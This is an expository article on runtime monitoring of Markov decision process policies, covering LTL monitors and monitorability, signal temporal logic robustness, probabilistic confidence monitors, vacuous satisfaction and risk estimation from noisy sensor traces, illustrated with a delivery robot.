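# Runtime monitoring of Markov decision processes: detecting when a running policy leaves its specified behaviour

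## What does it mean for a running policy to leave its specified behaviour?

In runtime monitoring, a program reads what a system does, step by step as it runs, and compares it with a written requirement. The practice belongs to runtime verification, a branch of computer science that grew out of model checking, in which software automatically proves that every possible run of a model meets a requirement. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The trace comes from only one run, usually the one under way.

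A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of a system that chooses actions without knowing exactly what will follow. The rule that picks the actions is called the policy. *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, traces the model to a problem that Richard Bellman posed in 1957, which was to decide when to inspect a machine, when to repair it and when to wait, if the machine makes both good and defective items and sometimes breaks down. MDPs are now also used to model robots, aircraft on a landing approach and hospital treatment plans. Engineers can specify a policy, or specify what it has to achieve, and still find that the system does something else in the field. This can mean any of four different events, and a monitor built to catch one of them can miss the rest.

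### The delivery robot

We use one example throughout, a delivery robot that carries parcels around a building. It must never enter a restricted zone, and it must reach its charger within 3 steps of a low-battery warning. At each step while the battery is low, the robot either goes to the charger, arriving one step later, or carries on with its deliveries. The specified policy goes to the charger with probability 0.9 and carries on with probability 0.1. The robot is late only if it carries on three times in a row, which happens with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If a software update shifts the two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the drifted policy makes the robot late with probability 0.3³ = 0.027.

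Describing the robot as an MDP means listing its states, its actions and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. A state must record where the robot is, whether the battery is low and how many steps have passed since the warning. Each state also has labels, the basic statements that are true in it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling as a function from states to sets of such statements. Three labels are enough here: *zone* (the robot is in the restricted zone), *warning* (the low-battery warning has just come on) and *charger* (the robot is at the charger).

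A policy settles what the MDP leaves open. It may look at the current state alone or at the whole history, and it may pick a fixed action or draw one at random. The robot's policy looks at the current state and draws at random. Once one fixes a policy π, no open choices remain, and the MDP turns into an ordinary Markov chain, the induced Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are averages over the actions that the policy might draw:

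P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

In the robot's chain, the warning state leads to the charger with probability 0.9 and, with probability 0.1, to a state where two of the three steps remain. That state and the one after it branch in the same way, which gives the three factors of 0.1.

A path is the full record of a run, with every state and action. A monitor usually receives only a trace, which is the sequence of observations so far. When sensors are noisy, one trace may match many paths. For now, the robot's monitor has a clear view of the labels and of which of the two options the robot takes.

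The specification is the written requirement. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the set of permitted paths. Engineers often write such a set in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about sequences. Its operators include "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". The robot's rule has two parts, "always not *zone*" and "always, if *warning*, then next *charger*, or next next *charger*, or next next next *charger*". A specification can also take other forms, such as a ceiling on a probability or the prescribed policy itself, and much of what follows depends on which form it takes.

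### Why check again once the robot is running?

Checking the robot's policy before deployment takes one line of arithmetic. For larger systems, software does the calculation. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies a tool of that name to trained policies for maintaining a network of bridges. The tool combines the policy with the MDP and passes the induced chain to Storm, a program that computes probabilities on such chains. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does this for a policy for treating sepsis. The tool builds only the states that the policy can reach, then computes quantities such as a patient's probability of survival under that policy.

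Such answers are exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. Leucker and Schallhart's first reason for monitoring is that an implementation can behave slightly differently from the model used in the proof. A proof may also rest on assumptions about the surroundings, which should be checked while the system runs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, whereas deployed systems meet disturbances and changing conditions. In the robot's building, the model would be wrong if someone fitted a new fire door on the way to the charger and the door stuck.

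Many policies are also too complicated to check. The robot's policy fits on one line, but a policy from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is usually a neural network. Deciding whether such a network ever picks an unsafe action within a given region of inputs is NP-hard, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Marzari and colleagues report times for the harder task of mapping all the unsafe inputs. On one benchmark, VCAS, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. Both methods examine single decisions, so they can miss a policy that looks sound at every step but goes wrong over a long run as small errors add up. Manganaris and colleagues add that many tools handle only fairly shallow networks of a simple type, while robot policies increasingly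 use transformers and diffusion models.

The policy may also change after the check. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* that learning agents may update their objectives or adopt new strategies as they learn.

Even if the model is right and neither the building nor the policy changes, the check gives only a probability. If a sound robot has a 0.001 probability of being late on each warning, the probability that it is late at least once over 1,000 warnings is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The owner cannot calculate beforehand on which day this will happen.

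Model checking determines whether all runs of a system lie inside the permitted set, while monitoring checks only one finite run and takes less computation. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two for requirements in the form of nondeterministic automata, simple machines that read a sequence symbol by symbol. Checking all runs is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking one run is NLOGSPACE-complete, which puts it in a much easier class. A monitor of this kind can also work on a black box for which nobody has a model, although a monitor that forecasts danger needs some basis for its forecast. Checking one run gives no information about runs that have not happened.

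### Four different events

The events that a monitor may report are these:

- A broken rule. The trace already contains a violation that no continuation can repair (a "bad prefix"). The robot has entered the restricted zone, or three steps have gone by since the warning and it is not at the charger.
- Excess risk. The rule still stands, but the probability of breaking it soon is above some limit. Skurka and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, attach a risk to every state, such as the chance that a landing aircraft will hit a vehicle on the runway, and ask whether the risk expected from the trace exceeds a threshold.
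- A failed bound. The specification caps a probability, and the true probability is now above the cap. Let the robot's owner require that the chance of a late arrival after a warning be at most 0.01.
- A change of policy. The actions no longer follow the prescribed probabilities. Gauthier and colleagues test for this as the run proceeds, and suggest uses such as checking that automated traders keep to a risk policy.

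Each of these can occur alone. In the table, the risk limit is a 0.05 probability of breaking the rule within the next three steps.

| What happens | Broken rule | Excess risk | Failed bound | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the specified policy, the robot skids into the zone at a spot where the chance of a skid is 0.001 per step | yes | no | no | no |
| Under the specified policy, the robot carries on twice after a warning, then reaches the charger in time | no | yes | no | no |
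| A sticking door now defeats one trip to the charger in five, but the robot, still under the specified policy, gets through at the first try | no | no | yes | no |
| A new policy always goes straight to the charger | no | no | no | yes |

The robot that carries on twice shows how much risk can rise within a few steps. When the warning comes on, the risk of lateness is 0.001. It rises to 0.01 after one decision to carry on and to 0.1 after two, which is over the limit. Nine times in ten, the robot goes to the charger at the next decision and isn't late. The alarm was still correct, because the risk had exceeded the limit.

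With the sticking door, the robot reaches the charger with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at each step, assuming it chooses again whenever it finds the door stuck. It is now late with probability 0.28³, or about 0.022, which is more than twice what the owner allows, even though the policy has not changed since it passed the check. A robot that gets through at the first try leaves a trace with no sign of trouble, because the bound applies to the probability of being late across all the runs that could have followed the warning. To detect the violation, a monitor has to apply a statistical test to evidence from many warnings.

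The policy that always goes straight to the charger is safer for the battery than the specified one, but it should still be reported because every number computed beforehand assumed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A change of policy can make the other checks wrong well before it does any visible harm. Under the drifted policy, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the true risk of lateness after a single decision to carry on is 0.3² = 0.09, which is already over the limit. A risk monitor that still uses the old policy computes 0.01 and raises no alarm.

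A departure also needs a minimum size. A shift from 0.9 to 0.8999 is strictly a departure, but it would be almost impossible to detect. Gauthier and colleagues face the same problem in testing whether players in a repeated game keep to an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by switching alone. They have to set a minimum deviation, since a test may never reliably detect arbitrarily small ones. For the robot, the owner might tolerate a shift to 0.8 and 0.2, because the probability of lateness is then 0.008, which is still within the cap.

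A late arrival proves that the robot broke the rule, but not that it has drifted. Lateness is 27 times as likely under the drifted policy as under the specified one, but the probability that a late robot has drifted also depends on how rare drift is. If one robot in a hundred has drifted, then a robot that has just been late once has drifted with probability 0.00027 / (0.00027 + 0.00099), or about 21%. It is more likely that the robot is still following the specified policy and was late by chance. Punctuality is also weak evidence that a robot has not drifted, because a drifted robot gets through 25 warnings without being late about half the time.

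Leucker and Schallhart define a failure as a deviation of the observed behaviour from the required behaviour. They define a fault as a deviation from the expected behaviour or state, which may or may not lead to a failure. Drift fits their notion of a fault, but a random policy can also produce a failure without a fault.

### Alarms, fallbacks and shields

Strictly speaking, runtime verification ends with the verdict, and how to respond to an alarm is a separate design decision. The simplest response is to halt the policy so that a person can step in, as Manganaris and colleagues describe. Another is to hand over to a second controller. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches from a high-performance controller to a simpler one with stronger guarantees. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version that can switch back once the system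 is safe and stable. The fallback need not do the same job as the original controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) mentions emergency braking, a safe hover and operation at restricted speed. A milder response keeps the policy but removes some of its actions, for example so that the robot cannot continue deliveries until it has charged. The right choice depends on which event set off the alarm. Sending the robot to its charger helps while the risk is high, but is too late once the deadline has passed. After a change of policy, it makes more sense to take the robot out of service and inspect the update.

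Taking away actions is similar to shielding, except that a shield acts without waiting for an alarm. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shielding as runtime enforcement that monitors the actions an agent proposes and overrides them if necessary. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place the shield either before the learning agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Their example is a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, when a detector could not yet find anything abnormal. To act that early, the shield has to plan ahead, which requires a model of the surroundings.

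Shields have the same weakness as the check before deployment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) states that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. A shield for the delivery robot would let it carry on twice and then force it to the charger, which rules out lateness as long as the trip there always succeeds. With the sticking door, the shielded robot is late with probability 0.28² × 0.2, or about 0.016. That is lower than 0.022 but still above the cap of 0.01.

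Even with a correct model, a shield may fail to enforce a bound on a probability. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes four moves, each time choosing between a harmless action and a risky one that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total probability of at most 0.1. The kind of shield they favour permits any action after which the agent could still keep the remaining risk within the limit. It therefore permits the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the harmless action afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at all four moves reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, without the shield ever blocking an action.

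## What can one trace prove about a temporal rule?

Linear temporal logic describes infinite runs, but a monitor receives only the beginning of one, so what a trace can prove depends on the rule. A few steps can be enough to prove that some rules are violated or that others are satisfied. For some rules, no finite trace can prove either.

A formula of LTL is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, each with its own set of labels. The simplest formula is a single label, such as *charger*, which holds if the label is true at the first step. Longer formulas use "not", "and", "or" and two temporal operators. "Next φ", written X φ, holds if φ holds for the sequence without its first step. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, holds if ψ holds at this step or a later one and φ holds at every step before that. The other operators are abbreviations: "eventually φ" (F φ) means "true until φ", and "always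 φ" (G φ) means "not eventually not φ". In this notation the delivery robot's charger rule is

G (*warning* → X *charger* ∨ XX *charger* ∨ XXX *charger*)

where → stands for "if … then" and ∨ for "or".

### Three verdicts

The standard way to apply such a formula to a finite trace comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. The verdict is "false" if no infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "true" if every continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A trace with the verdict "false" is called a bad prefix, and one with the verdict "true" a good prefix. Their example is the rule that *p* must not happen before a program calls its *init* function, written ¬*p* U *init*. The trace is inconclusive until one of the two happens. The rule is then permanently broken if *p* came first, or permanently satisfied if *init* did, even if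 *p* happens later.

Older versions of LTL for finite traces had only two verdicts. Bauer and colleagues think this is misleading, because a tester needs to know whether a rule is definitely true or may still be violated.

A firm verdict never changes, since any continuation of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix. The monitor also reaches it at the earliest step at which it could be justified. These guarantees hold for every LTL formula, but they don't determine how often the monitor reaches a firm verdict.

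### A monitor for the charger rule

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) uses a Moore machine as the monitor. This machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each state and observation, and an output for each state. For the charger rule, five states are enough, because the machine has to track only how many steps remain before the earliest open deadline.

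| State | Next state if the robot is at the charger | Next state if it is not | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Idle | undecided |
| Three left | Idle | Two left | undecided |
| Two left | Idle | One left | undecided |
| One left | Idle | Violated | undecided |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | violated |

The one exception is that the machine moves to Three left if *warning* is true while it is in Idle, or while the robot is at the charger with a deadline open. A second warning during an open deadline needs no extra state, because any later visit to the charger that meets the first deadline also meets the second. Covering the restricted zone as well requires an arrow from every state to Violated, taken whenever *zone* is true.

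Here is the machine on two traces. The robot is on time in the first and late in the second.

| Step | Labels, first trace | State | Labels, second trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Idle | none | Idle |
| 2 | *warning* | Three left | *warning* | Three left |
| 3 | none | Two left | none | Two left |
| 4 | *charger* | Idle | none | One left |
| 5 | none | Idle | none | Violated |
| 6 | none | Idle | *charger* | Violated |

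In the second trace the robot reaches the charger at step 6, but the machine stays in Violated. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls a state the machine cannot leave a trap state, and every state with a firm verdict is one.

One trace can refute the charger rule but cannot prove it. The verdict on the first trace is still "undecided" at the end because no state of this machine has the output "satisfied". The robot could always ignore the next warning, so a robot that has responded to every warning on time for ten years gets the same verdict as one switched on a minute ago.

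Running the machine takes one table lookup per step, and it stores only its current state. Building it can take far more work, because the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In practice the machines tend to be small. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the LTL formulas in a well-known collection of real specifications, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

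Formula progression avoids the construction. The monitor keeps a formula in place of a state, and after each observation it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. A label turns into "true" or "false". X φ turns into φ. G φ turns into "φ′ and G φ", where φ′ is the rewritten φ, and φ U ψ turns into "ψ′, or φ′ and φ U ψ". Writing R for the charger rule, the second trace gives

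- after step 2: R ∧ (*charger* ∨ X *charger* ∨ XX *charger*)
- after step 3: R ∧ (*charger* ∨ X *charger*)
- after step 4: R ∧ *charger*
- after step 5: false

These are the states of the machine again, except that the monitor writes each one down only when it gets there.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved that progression gives exactly the three-valued verdicts, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The result depends on a simplifier that recognises every formula that is always true or always false. For example, "next *a*, or next not *a*" is true before the run begins, but a simplifier that looks only at the current step cannot detect this until it reads one more observation. A complete simplifier can translate the formula and its negation into automata at every step, but this is slow. Without any simplifier, the formula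 can grow exponentially. Progression therefore suits long formulas when a run will visit only a small part of them, while a compiled machine suits a monitor that must use a fixed amount of computation per step.

### Rules that no finite trace can settle

The charger rule is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite number of steps. "Eventually *charger*" is a guarantee (or co-safety) property, which a finite trace can confirm but never refute. A liveness property is one that no finite trace can refute. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues give a new proof.

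Suppose that the robot's owner drops the deadline and asks only that every warning should eventually lead to a visit to the charger:

G (*warning* → F *charger*)

Every finite trace is now inconclusive, because the warnings may then go on for ever with no visit to the charger, which breaks the rule, or the robot may stay at the charger for ever, which keeps it. The monitor would therefore raise no alarm even if the robot stood in a corridor with a flat battery for a month.

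Researchers call a rule monitorable if a monitor can be useful for it, but they disagree about how useful the monitor must be. The weakest definition requires that at least one trace lead to a firm verdict. Bauer and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which requires that a firm verdict remain possible after every trace. If a trace rules out any future firm verdict, they call it an "ugly" prefix. The rule "infinitely often *a*, or next *b*" meets the weakest definition but not the stricter one. If *b* holds at the second step, the rule is true whatever happens later, but if *b* does not hold, the monitor will never reach a verdict.

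All safety and guarantee properties meet the stricter definition, and so do some rules that are neither, such as "(*p* or *q*) until *r*, or always *p*". If the trace so far has neither proved nor disproved this rule, a step with *r* proves it, and a step with none of the three labels disproves it.

Many rules that engineers want fail the test. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports that the monitor of Bauer and colleagues is inconclusive on every trace for 43 of 97 formulas (44%) from a collection of common specification patterns. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) describes the same formulas more cautiously, as having at least one prefix after which no verdict can come. The second description is safer because it matches what failing the stricter definition means. Some of the 43 formulas may still produce a verdict on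 some traces.

The simplest remedy is to put the deadline back. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a test that one can apply to the text of a formula in metric temporal logic, which is LTL with time limits on its operators. A monitor can detect every violation if each "until" without a time limit lies inside an odd number of negations, and every satisfaction if each lies inside an even number. Written out with "eventually", which is a form of "until", the rule with no deadline is

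¬F (*warning* ∧ ¬F *charger*)

The outer F lies inside one negation and the inner F inside two, so the formula passes neither test. If the inner F gets a limit of three steps, only the outer F counts in the tests, and a monitor can catch every violation. But somebody has to choose that limit. If the owner would have accepted four steps, some of the alarms will flag acceptable behaviour.

If the run ends, as an episode in reinforcement learning does, the monitor can use finite-trace semantics instead. Every formula is then either true or false of the completed trace, so the rule with no deadline gets a verdict when the robot's shift ends. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) classifies prefixes by whether all, only some or none of their possible endings would satisfy the rule, and the monitor can do the same during the shift.

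*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses a finite-trace logic in which "next φ" is false at the last step because no next step exists. So if the battery warning comes on at the last step of the shift, the charger rule counts as broken even though the robot still had three steps left to comply. Amjad and colleagues object generally to using finite-trace semantics for monitoring, because the system usually keeps running after the observation stops.

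A compromise called RV-LTL keeps the firm verdicts but replaces "inconclusive" with a presumptive verdict, the one that would apply if the run stopped now. For the rule with no deadline, this is "presumably false" while a warning is open and "presumably true" otherwise. An operator would find this useful, but the presumptive verdict can keep switching forever and carries no guarantee.

Mascle and colleagues instead use robust LTL, which has five truth values. For "always *p*", the values distinguish whether *p* holds at every step, at all but finitely many steps, infinitely often while also failing infinitely often, only finitely often, or never. Four bits encode the five values, and the monitor outputs true, false or "?" for each bit. Their example is a drone that should be stable throughout its mission but has a shaky take-off in bad weather. An ordinary monitor reports a violation in the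 first minutes, and its verdict cannot change afterwards. The robust monitor reports a partial violation and, once the drone steadies, a partial satisfaction.

All 97 formulas are monitorable in this scheme, and the worst-case complexity of building the monitor is no higher than before. Once a drone has been stable at one step and unstable at another, two of the four bits are known, but a finite trace still cannot determine either of the other two. They record whether the drone will be stable from some point on and whether it will be stable infinitely often.

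### How far from a violation?

A rule about labels treats a robot one centimetre outside the restricted zone the same as a robot at the other end of the building. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities. Its robustness value is positive when the trace satisfies the rule and negative when the trace violates it, and the size of the value is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

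*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a software library for such monitors, defines the robustness of "*f* > *c*" at a given time as *f* − *c*. Negation flips the sign, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. "Always" takes the lowest value over its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest. In the paper's example, a control signal has to stay at or below 1.1. One run has robustness +0.048 because its highest point is 0.048 below the limit, and another has −0.198 because its highest point is 0.198 above it.

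Suppose the robot must always stay more than 0.5 m from the zone, and its distances over four steps are 2.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.6 m. The margins are 1.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 1.1, and "always" takes the smallest, +0.3. Suppose the robot must also come within 0.2 m of the charger in one of the three steps after a warning, and its distances at those steps are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.1 m. The margins are −3.8, −1.3 and +0.1, and "eventually" takes the largest, +0.1. The robustness of the two rules together is the smaller of the two values, +0.1.

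The second figure is available only once the window has closed. RTAMT therefore rewrites a rule about a bounded future as a rule about the past and evaluates it after a fixed delay, which is three steps for the charger rule.

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) applied robustness values to robot policies treated as black boxes. They recorded runs in a racing game and on a navigation task, scored each run against the rules, and used the scores to decide how to retrain. Across six rules, the satisfaction rate rose by 43.8% on average. The worst violation became milder for only three of the six, so a policy can break a rule less often while its worst violation stays as severe. They also warn that robustness is not calibrated across formulas. For example, a margin of 0.3 metres is not comparable to a margin of 0.3 seconds, but the "and" of two rules compares them directly.

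Robustness measures a margin rather than a probability. A robot 0.3 m outside its permitted limit has the same robustness on a dry floor as on ice. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor needs some known or assumed information about how the robot moves.

### What probability adds

The classic monitor cannot reach a verdict on the rule with no deadline because it considers every continuation of the trace, however implausible. If the robot's moves follow a Markov chain, most of those continuations have probability zero. Fischer uses this fact to build a monitor that gives a verdict and a measure of confidence for any LTL formula. It works without a model of the chain, provided that the chain is finite, its states are observable, and every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, a known bound.

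The monitor uses the chain that makes the observed trace most likely. This chain contains only the states and transitions that have occurred, with probabilities equal to their observed frequencies. Computing the probability that the rule holds given the trace would require a prior distribution over chains, and Fischer argues that such a prior makes no sense for systems that somebody designed rather than drew at random. To track how much of the rule is still undecided, the monitor pairs each state with the state of an automaton for the formula.

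The classic monitor can never decide the rule "eventually the robot stays on the ground floor for good", or FG *ground*. Fischer works through a trace that we can set in the robot's building. The robot spends five steps upstairs and one in the ground-floor hall, then repeats the sequence depot, charger, charger three times, for 15 observations in all. In four of its five transitions from upstairs, the robot stays there, so the most likely chain gives it probability 0.8 of staying upstairs and 0.2 of moving to the hall. The hall leads to the depot and the depot to the charger, each with probability 1. From the charger, the robot stays with probability 0.6 and goes to the depot with probability 0.4.

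In this chain the robot can never leave the pair {depot, charger}. The pair is a bottom component, which is a set of states where each state can reach every other and none leads out. A chain read off a single trace has exactly one bottom component if its last state has occurred before, because every state in the trace leads to the last one. With probability 1, the run enters this component and visits each of its states infinitely often. Whether an LTL formula is true then depends only on which states the component contains, so the formula holds with probability 0 or 1. Here both states are on the ground floor, so the verdict is "true". If the last state is new, the monitor outputs "?", which can happen only finitely often in a finite chain.

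The real chain may of course have an exit that the robot has not yet taken. If so, the exit has probability at least p_min, and the robot has avoided it each time it left the state in question. Let *m* be the number of times that the robot has left the least-used state of the bottom component. Any chain in which the verdict might be wrong then makes the trace less likely than the best chain does, by a factor of at least

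(1 / (1 − p_min))^m

This likelihood ratio is the confidence. The robot left the depot three times and the charger five times, so *m* = 3, and with p_min = 0.1 the confidence is only 1.37. For a confidence of 100, the robot would have to leave the least-used state 44 times.

The start of the same trace shows why a low confidence score is unreliable. After five steps upstairs, the only state in the chain is "upstairs", and the verdict is "false". The robot has left that state and come straight back four times, so the confidence is 1.52. This is higher than the confidence after all 15 observations, even though the monitor later reversed the early verdict. Fischer proves that the verdict is eventually correct with probability 1 and that the confidence then grows without limit, but the monitor's output does not show when that point has been reached.

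Updating the verdict takes amortised O(log *n*) time per step for a trace of length *n*. In a small experiment, Fischer used 100 sampled runs and a fixed total number of steps to estimate how often a family of chains satisfies a rule. The true figure was about 0.58. One method divided the steps equally among the runs, and the other followed each run until the confidence reached 100. The second method reached the right value much faster for chains with small components, but it was less efficient for large components because each run took a long time to visit every state often enough.

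In an earlier series of papers, Sistla and colleagues monitored hidden Markov models, whose states are visible only through ambiguous outputs. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues (2020) summarise the result in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains*. If the model is known in advance, a monitor can reject with probability 1 every run that breaks the rule and still have a positive probability of accepting runs that keep it. If the model is unknown, such monitors exist only for a restricted class of rules.

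Esparza and colleagues do not assume that the model is known, but they observe the states directly, as Fischer later did. Their monitor restarts the system whenever the run seems to have settled in a set of states that would break the rule. If the rule has any chance of holding, then with probability 1 the monitor restarts only finitely many times and the run after the last restart satisfies the rule. This cautious monitor can take exponentially long. In one family of chains whose size grows with *n*, it restarts each time the system lingers in a state on the way to its goal, and the expected number of steps before the last restart is at least 2ⁿ. A bolder version waits for more evidence before each restart and needs nearly the fewest restarts possible. Restarting works on a test bench, but a robot in the field that has driven into the restricted zone cannot start over, so Fischer's score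 is more useful there.

The bold monitor also raises its threshold each time the run seems to settle in a new set of states, a precaution that Fischer's score lacks. Suppose the robot is in a row of 50 rooms with the charger at the far end, and at each step it stays in its room with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves on to the next. In any one room, the chance of staying 44 times in a row is just under 1%, and if that happens, Fischer's score for the conclusion that the robot will never reach the charger rises above 100. Over 50 rooms, the chance that this happens at least once is about 39%. The score is a likelihood ratio for one trace at one moment, so a score of 100 should not be read as an error rate of 1%.

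The three assumptions are also hard for a deployed policy to meet. Bauer and colleagues explain that the first matters because a monitor usually sees only some of a program's variables. Seeing the same values twice therefore does not show that the system is in the same state or can repeat the loop forever. For example, two visits to the charger look identical to the monitor even if the battery has aged in between.

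The second assumption is that the chain stays fixed. An MDP with a fixed policy induces a Markov chain, but if the policy depends on history, the observed state must include that history. If a software update changes the policy during the run, the counts combine data from two chains and the guarantee no longer applies.

Fischer shows that without a positive bound p_min, the confidence would never exceed 1, because an exit could always be too rare to have shown up. Setting the bound too high is worse than having none, because the monitor can then report a wrong verdict with high confidence. Suppose engineers set p_min to 0.1 because the policy never picks an action with a lower probability, but on each departure from the depot the robot has a 0.001 chance of getting stuck upstairs for good. Every run will eventually break the rule FG *ground*. Yet about 96% of runs get through their first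 44 departures without getting stuck, and by then the monitor reports "true" with a confidence of over 100. With the correct bound of 0.001, reaching the same confidence takes 4,603 departures. The bound has to cover the surroundings as well as the policy, and engineers know least about rare events in the surroundings.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

If the low-battery warning never comes on, the monitor for the charger rule stays in Idle. The trace contains no violation, but it also gives no evidence about whether the robot goes to the charger when it should. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. An "if … then" rule holds on any trace where the "if" part never comes true.

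A trace can have positive robustness even if it never tested the rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider a rule that a request signal of at least 3 must lead to a grant signal of at least 3 within five time units. In one of their traces, the request never reaches 3. The ordinary robustness is +1, but this measures only how far the request stayed below its threshold. Their library can also compute the robustness of the outputs alone, with the inputs held fixed. Here that value is infinite, which means that no output could have broken the rule given those inputs.

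Bacchiani measured vacuity in policies trained to satisfy temporal rules. The test changes the rule so that the required response is impossible, and then checks whether a successful trace still passes. For the charger rule, replacing *charger* with "false" leaves "always not *warning*". A trace that passes this stricter rule never needed the charger. The vacuity score is

V = 1 − Pr(the stricter rule fails, given that the original rule holds)

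If one successful trace in ten contains a warning, the score is 0.9.

In a version of the taxi benchmark, the taxi must return to a particular place after a maintenance warning. Bacchiani trained policies with three kinds of reward, and all of them learned to pick up and drop off the passenger without ever triggering the warning. They satisfied the rule, but the maintenance clause held only vacuously.

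Another benchmark, FrozenLake, has two eight-move routes to the goal. One crosses a square that requires the agent to visit a reset square afterwards, and the other avoids that square. Both routes earn the same reward and satisfy the rule with probability 1, so these usual measures cannot distinguish them. The kind of reward affected which route the policies learned. Policies rewarded only for satisfying the rule at the end had vacuity scores 0.237 higher, on average, than comparable policies. Policies rewarded for progress towards satisfying it had scores 0.165 lower.

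A water-tank benchmark had a vacuity score of 0 because its successful runs triggered the rules about switching between modes. All these environments are small enough for exact calculation of the score, but Bacchiani notes that larger ones would need statistical estimates.

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the clause mattered in training. A policy that satisfies the strong rule with probability 1 also satisfies the weak one, so it is optimal in both experiments, and any difference between the results may only reflect how the learner chose between equally good policies. Many weakened formulas also don't make a sensible comparison. An audit of 173 published specifications covered 4,526 places where one might weaken a formula, and only 631 passed a basic check for this.

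A monitor in the field can easily count how often it enters the state Three left and report that number next to the verdict. A verdict of no violations is evidence of compliance after 1,000 warnings, but not if the warning never came on. The robot may also have learned to recharge so early that it never triggers the warning. The count then stays at zero however long the robot runs, and engineers who want to know how the robot responds to a warning will have to trigger one themselves.

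## How is risk estimated when the monitor cannot see the state?

So far, the delivery robot's monitor has observed the robot's position and actions without error. Most monitors depend on sensors, which make mistakes. A camera may report that a vehicle is beside the runway when it is on the runway, and a charging station may fail to register a docked robot. The monitor must then use the trace to estimate which states the system could be in, how likely each state is, and how dangerous it would be.

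Junges and colleagues solved this problem for systems that mix known probabilities with unknown choices. In their main example, a plane is on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle may be about to cross the runway. A perception module on the plane estimates where the vehicle is, and its estimates improve as the plane gets closer. The monitor receives only these estimates and must determine from them whether the plane can land or should go around.

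The model combines two MDPs. One describes the world, here the positions of the plane and the vehicle. The other describes the sensor, which takes the state of the world as input and produces a random observation. A state of the combined model pairs a world state with a sensor state, and the probability of moving to a new pair is the product of the two parts' transition probabilities. Giving the sensor its own states is useful if its errors come in bursts, for example because a camera stays fogged for several steps.

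### State risk and trace risk

The method starts from a state risk, which assigns each state s a number r(s) ≥ 0. This number is often the probability of a crash within the next H steps, but it can also be an expected time or cost. A model checker such as Storm can compute it from a temporal formula. For the delivery robot under its specified policy, the state risk is the probability of being late. It is 0.1 after two decisions to carry on and 0 at the charger.

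A monitor that could see the state would only have to look up r(s). If it has only a trace τ, it has to consider every path ω that could have produced τ and average the risks of their final states, giving more weight to the likelier paths. For a fixed policy π, the trace risk is

R_π(τ) = Σ_ω Pr_π(ω | τ) · r(last(ω))

where last(ω) is the final state of the path. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

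Pr_π(ω | τ) = Pr(τ | ω) · Pr_π(ω) / Pr_π(τ)

- Pr_π(ω) is the probability that the system takes this path at all. It multiplies the probability of the first state by two factors for each step, the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state.
- Pr(τ | ω) is the probability of these observations if the system did take the path. It multiplies the probabilities of the single observations. The policy does not appear in it, because the sensor responds only to states.
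- Pr_π(τ) is the overall probability of the observations, which is the sum of the product of the other two factors over all paths. Dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1.

If nobody knows the policy, the monitor takes the worst case:

R(τ) = sup_π R_π(τ)

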